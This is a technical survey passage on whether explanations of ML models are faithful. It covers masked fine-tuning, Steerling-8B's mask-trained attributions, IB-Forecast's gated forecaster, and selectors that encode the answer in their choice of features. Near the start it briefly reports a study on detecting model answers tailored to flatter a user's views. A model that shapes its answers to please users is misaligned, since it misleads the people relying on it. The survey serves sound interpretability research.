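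More recent results are more favorable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer to a related question, such as one about a similar heart patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations helped predict the answers of every model tested. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and model judges, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

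Explanations seem to help less in finding hidden influences. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that other models had tailored to a user's views. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised this score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the views came from the user, and by no detectable amount when they came from a tool.

These findings are compatible because an explanation that cites debt may correctly predict what happens when an applicant's debt rises, and still mislead someone who asks about religion. If most of the changed questions in a test concern debt or income, such explanations will score well.

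## Training models so that their explanations can be checked

An ordinary model never learns how to handle missing inputs, so a test that removes inputs partly measures how the model responds to unfamiliar data. Developers can avoid this by training the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with a fixed amount missing. Later work extends the idea to any amount of missing text, to language-model pretraining and to forecasting.

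### Masked fine-tuning

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn from texts in which mask tokens hide about 15% of the words, but a removal test can hide all of them. Fine-tuning a model for a task may also make it lose its ability to handle mask tokens altogether. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) propose masked fine-tuning as a solution in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They leave half of each training batch intact so that the model still learns the normal task. In each text in the other half, they mask a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%.

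Unlike ROAR, this lets developers test the same model that they deploy, and check an explanation of a single prediction.

The test works like Recursive ROAR but doesn't retrain the model. It masks the highest-ranked tokens, for example the top 10%, recomputes the explanation for the masked text, masks the next 10%, and continues until every token is masked.

Madsen and colleagues trained two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five runs for each. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall, and on some datasets it rose. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger model failed to learn two sets of questions about short stories in up to three of five runs. When the researchers masked every training text instead of half, accuracy fell and training often became unstable.

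One of two checks on whether masked text had become normal input for the models used fully masked text. Such text reveals only its length, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning reached this level, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did not.

The other check is a statistical test called MaSF. It records the network's usual internal values on validation texts, then calculates how unusual the values for a new text are. This check is necessary because masking based on an explanation isn't random. It may remove every word of praise and leave "the" and "of", a pattern that random masking rarely produces. After masked fine-tuning, texts masked in the order given by each explanation method almost always passed, which means only that the test found nothing unusual. A few datasets failed when everything was masked, which Madsen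 and colleagues attribute to a shortage of fully masked texts in the validation data.

### Nine importance measures

The table shows how well nine importance measures did on two of the datasets. As with Recursive ROAR, 0% means the measure did no better than random masking, and 100% means the model's performance fell immediately to its level on fully masked text.

| Importance measure | Film-review sentences | Questions about short stories |
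|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 40% | 96% |
| Gradient, sum of absolute slopes | 40% | 96% |
| Gradient × input, signed | −12% | 66% |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 24% | 92% |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 106% | 136% |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 45% | 98% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171% | 136% |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 55% | 96% |
| Beam search | 187% | 139% |

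Signed measures can score above 100% because they first remove the words that support the correct label. The remaining words point to the wrong label, so the model does worse than it would with no words. Unsigned measures can't distinguish words that support the correct label from words that point to the wrong one, so comparing signed and unsigned measures directly is unfair.

Measures based on masking did best across the datasets, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes them more faithful. But the test favours these measures, because leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of masking them, which is what the test measures, and beam search looks for the order with the best test score. The researchers also made no comparison with ordinary models, because they consider the test invalid for them. Gradients scored higher than under Recursive ROAR (40% compared with 26%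 on the film-review sentences), but Recursive ROAR uses different models and can leak the label. The results are therefore better evidence that masked fine-tuning improves the test than that it improves the explanations.

Training on randomly masked texts also teaches a model to treat the mask as an unknown word, not as the absence of a word. This is because the model does best if it estimates the probability of each label given the visible words. In "[mask] good", the hidden word could be "very", "quite" or "not", and a well-trained model allows for all of them. Masking a word that is predictable from the others therefore changes the model's output little, so the word seems unimportant, as it does with conditional Shapley values and likely replacement words.

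### Masks from the start of training

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built by the company Guide Labs, learns the mask token during pretraining. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling-8B learns to restore tokens masked at random positions. It writes text by filling in blocks of 64 masks. During instruction tuning, Guide Labs also masked tokens in users' prompts so that incomplete prompts would be normal input too.

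The definition of faithfulness mentioned earlier, which depends on stated changes and a tolerance, comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's paper on Steerling-8B. It has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change to the input:

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

Here Δℓ is the measured change in the output score, the hatted term is the change that the attributions predict, and ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. If the attributions predict that masking "debt" will lower the output score by 2 and it falls by 1.8, the difference is 0.2, so the attribution passes at a tolerance of 0.5. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs.

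An explanation can count as agreeing with a model only if it gives a prediction before anyone runs the model on the altered input. Leave-one-out scores come from running the model with single words removed, so repeating those results doesn't count as a prediction. A user could still test whether the scores predict the effect of masking several words together.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. The first stage used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days. The resulting model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size had averages from 48.2% to 67.3%. The company describes the gap as about 10% and notes that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

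The gap was larger after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five other models. LLaDA 8B, which is also trained to fill in masked text, scored 54.7%. These models differ in their data and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability.

Smaller experiments give a better estimate of how one part of the design, the concept module, affects performance. Steerling-8B passes its predictions through this module, which represents them as a sum of contributions from concepts such as a topic or a tone. Guide Labs trained models with and without the module at several sizes and found that the drop in performance from adding it did not grow with scale. But both models in each comparison used the same kind of training, so the experiments don't show how training a model to predict masked tokens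 affects performance compared with training it to predict the next token.

Too much masking lowers a model's test scores. During pretraining, the typical masking rate rose from 20% to 80%, and scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, began to fall about halfway through. In a later experiment with the same data and starting model, varying the masking rate uniformly gave an MMLU score of 41.6%, while masking about 80% of tokens gave 28.0%. Developers therefore have to balance training on heavily masked texts against training on texts with enough context to learn from.

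### Between a mask and a word

Steerling-8B explains its outputs with Integrated Gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. This is a better baseline than an embedding of zeros, because the model was trained on masks. The calculation also uses blends of the mask and the actual word, such as an embedding halfway between the mask and "good". The training described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses only whole masks and whole words, so its description of the calculation as following "a path of states the model was trained on" is true only of the two ends of the path.

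The "not good" example shows why the blends matter. Let n and g be 0 for a mask and 1 for the word, with values in between for blends, and compare

$$f = 2g - 3ng, \qquad f' = 2g - 3ng + 6n(1-n)(n-g)$$

The extra term is zero whenever n is 0 or 1, so the two models give the same output for every combination of words and masks. They therefore fit masked training text equally well. But when both words move from mask to word together, Integrated Gradients gives "good" +0.5 in the first model and −0.5 in the second. The scores add up to −1 in both models, so a completeness check doesn't reveal the difference.

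The published formula describes the path of one token and doesn't specify whether the others move with it. If the others stay in place, then by completeness a token's score equals the output for the full text minus the output with that token masked, and the blends don't affect it. One extra run of the model would then give the exact answer that Integrated Gradients approximates in many steps. If the others move too, the scores can differ from the effect of masking one token, which is how the paper defines input attribution. In the first model above, masking "good" alone changes the output by −1, not +0.5.

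Guide Labs has its own evidence that unfamiliar internal states cause problems. It tried to steer the pretrained model towards chosen topics by adding a concept's vector to the numbers inside the network. About a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strong the addition, and the text got worse. The company thought this happened because the model hadn't seen such additions in training, and steering improved after it trained the model on them. Blends of masks and words may work better because the model is familiar with both, but the blends themselves may be unfamiliar, so they should be tested.

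The concept module doesn't solve this problem. Its last step is linear, so the score of an output token splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. But the split starts from numbers the transformer has already computed, so it can show that the concept "sports" raised the probability of "goal", but not which words in the prompt activated "sports". By the company's measure, concepts account for 89% of the output after instruction tuning, and this figure includes concepts with no human description.

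The paper's four interpretability metrics do not test the input scores. They measure whether the model detects the right concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of the output passes through concepts, and whether each concept favours related words. Guide Labs designed the model, chose the metrics and has a commercial interest in the result. A direct test would be easy, because masks are normal input for this model. An evaluator could mask each word of a few thousand prompts and compare the change in output with the change the scores predict.

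### A forecaster with gates

Developers can also build a model that first selects some of its inputs as the explanation and then predicts from them. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to forecasting. Its model, IB-Forecast, reads 96 past time steps of several variables and forecasts the next 96 to 720.

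IB-Forecast first removes what it treats as background. It subtracts each variable's average μ over the window, divides by its standard deviation σ, and subtracts a learned seasonal profile Q, such as the usual daily curve of electricity use. This leaves the deviations

$$D=\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}-Q$$

Suppose electricity use at 6 p.m. is normally 1.2 standard deviations above average and today it is 1.5 above. The deviation is 0.3.

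The model then cuts each variable's deviations into patches of 12 time steps. A small transformer called the gate network reads the patches and opens or closes a gate for each one. An open gate passes the deviations on unchanged, and a closed gate replaces them with zeros. Zero means "as usual for this time of day", which is a more realistic substitute than a raw value of zero. From the gated deviations, a second network forecasts future deviations, and the model adds the seasonal profile, scale and average back:

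$$\hat Y=\sigma\big(h(m\odot D)+Q'\big)+\mu$$

Here m is the pattern of open and closed gates, h is the second network, and Q′ is the seasonal profile for the forecast period. Training rewards accurate forecasts and penalises the model if the share of open gates differs from a chosen budget.

Across five datasets of weather and electrical transformer temperature, IB-Forecast had an average squared error of 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the best black-box model, TQNet, and 0.358 for the next-best interpretable model. On road-traffic data with 862 variables, IB-Forecast's error was 9% higher than TQNet's. These accuracy results seem to come from a setting that restricts the model less than the one used for the explanations. When IB-Forecast used only 13% to 20% of the deviations, its errors were still only slightly higher than with the full input, by up to 3.5% for squared error and up to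 about 6% for absolute error.

Zheng and colleagues measured faithfulness by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, with both scaled so that hiding every deviation counts as 1. The gates, which left 14% to 20% of the patches open, scored 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85 on three datasets, while the best scores for other explanations of the same model were 0.82, 0.64 and 0.77. The gates were likely to score well because the test replaces deleted readings with the seasonal pattern and keeps the original average and scale, exactly as a closed gate does. But it still mattered that each gate was either fully open or fully closed. When the researchers allowed gates to be partly open, the score on one dataset fell from 0.96 to 0.62, because a little of every patch got through.

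### What the gates guarantee

Zheng and colleagues state that, for a given average, scale and seasonal profile, the forecast depends only on the explanation. This is true because they count the pattern of open and closed gates as part of the explanation. Readings behind closed gates still affect the forecast, because they help determine the average, the scale and which gates open. The 14–20% figure is therefore the share of deviations that reach the second network, not the share of observations that influence the forecast.

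The faithfulness scores suggest that hidden readings affect the gates. If the gates stayed fixed during the test, deleting the selected patches would give a comprehensiveness of exactly 1, and keeping only those patches would give a sufficiency of exactly 0. The reported values were instead 1.02 and 0.07 on one of the transformer datasets and 0.93 and 0.08 on the weather data, probably because the gate network chose different patches when the readings changed.

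This dependence is a problem because the gate network can pass information to the second network through its choice of which patches to open. Suppose a shop's sales tomorrow depend only on whether today's sales were above normal. The gate network could close the patch for today, open Monday's patch when today's sales were high, and open Tuesday's when they were low. The second network could then learn to forecast high sales when it receives numbers in Monday's place and low sales when it receives them in Tuesday's. The forecasts would be accurate, but the explanation would name Monday or Tuesday instead of today.

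In IB-Forecast, each variable has eight patches, and the model typically opens one or two of them. That allows 36 patterns per variable, enough to encode a rough version of a number. Training adds noise to the gates and penalises gates whose probability of opening departs from a set value, which discourages such a code but doesn't rule it out.

The paper doesn't test for codes directly. The closest evidence comes from artificial data in which a known pulse affected the future. With a strong penalty on the gates, the gate probabilities ranked a time step inside the pulse above one outside it 91% of the time, so the selection was not an arbitrary code. Another version of the data added a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the pulse. There the figure was 88% with the strong penalty, but between 9% and 36% with the weaker penalty that the paper uses on seven of its eight real datasets, because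 the model selected the decoy. The explanation may still have been true of a model that relied on the decoy, but a user could easily mistake the decoy for the cause.

### Answers hidden in the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that a selector could pass the class to a predictor through its choice of words. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed an extreme case of this with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. When the selector could show the predictor only one pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image.

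One pixel of a handwritten digit contains almost no information about which digit it is. The selector had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, using different positions for different digits. The predictor only had to learn the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class and has at least as many features as there are classes, a selector penalised for each feature it shows will show at most one. Training therefore favours the code over a faithful explanation.

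The same kind of training can also produce explanations that omit the inputs determining which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, makes a heart scan the best guide, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. If the selector shows the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, the predictor can infer the troponin result from that choice, so the explanations omit troponin even though it matters for every patient.

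Retraining a model on the selected inputs does not expose a code, because the new model can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues therefore introduced EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on inputs with random gaps. These gaps carry no information about the class, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible values. Given the pixels that L2X selected, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. The same paper also proposes REAL-X, which trains the predictor on inputs with random gaps and trains the selector separately. EVAL-X was right 86.7% of the time on the pixels that REAL-X selected.

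Masked fine-tuning has the same advantage. The classifier learns from random gaps, so it cannot learn a private code with an explanation method. IB-Forecast trains its gate network and forecaster together, as L2X does, so those two could learn one. To test for this, researchers could train a second forecaster on randomly chosen patches, then give it the patches that the gates select. If its error were much higher than IB-Forecast's, the choice of patches would probably be carrying information.

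*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) traces part of the problem to the use of a fixed value to replace hidden inputs. In its example, temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. Coffee and hot chocolate matter on cold days, while coffee, iced coffee and iced tea matter on warm ones. If a selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day, the predictor learns that 0 means warm. The predictor loses no accuracy, but the explanation leaves out temperature on those days.

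Ellinson and colleagues therefore fill gaps with values drawn at random from the data. A predictor can't easily distinguish a random temperature from a real one, so the gap is hard to use as a signal. If the replacement also fits the visible inputs, the predictor can't distinguish the two at all. Such replacements are hard to generate, so in practice the method draws each value independently. A predictor could still detect unlikely combinations, such as a freezing day with high sales of iced tea, but learning to do so is much harder than learning that a zero marks a gap. IB-Forecast always fills closed patches with zeros, but could use random deviations instead.

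Random gaps and random values don't prevent a selector from leaving out evidence against its prediction. It could classify a mixed review as positive and show only "great", hiding "dull" and "slow". An accurate evaluator would then classify the visible text as positive too. Hsia and colleagues showed that selections that encode the label can reach the best possible score even on EVAL-X.

### Models already in use

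These training methods do not explain a model that is already in use. Masked fine-tuning produces a new classifier, which may rely on different words even if it is as accurate as the original. The developer would have to deploy the new model to benefit. Retraining is practical for a small classifier if the developer has the weights and the training data, but a customer who can use a model only through a company's website has neither.

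Most chatbots also generate text from left to right and have no trained mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masks to the input during training while the model still learns to predict the next token, but they leave this to future work. They also suggest using the prompt to tell the model what a redaction marker means, as in the tests of self-explanations. This needs no training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model handles partly redacted text sensibly.

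A developer can also leave the deployed model unchanged and train an evaluator to imitate it. Jethani and colleagues note that an explanation can target a trained model's output instead of the true label. The developer would record the deployed model's outputs for many complete inputs, then train the evaluator to predict those outputs from randomly masked versions of the inputs. This requires no access to the deployed model's weights, and the deployed model never receives an incomplete input.

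However, the evaluator measures how well the visible inputs predict the output, not which inputs the deployed model reads. In the earlier example of two correlated measurements, the model f = x₂ ignores x₁, but an evaluator that saw only x₁ = 1 would still learn to predict 0.8. A bank could use this method to find a few facts that predict its decisions, but not to prove that its model used those facts.
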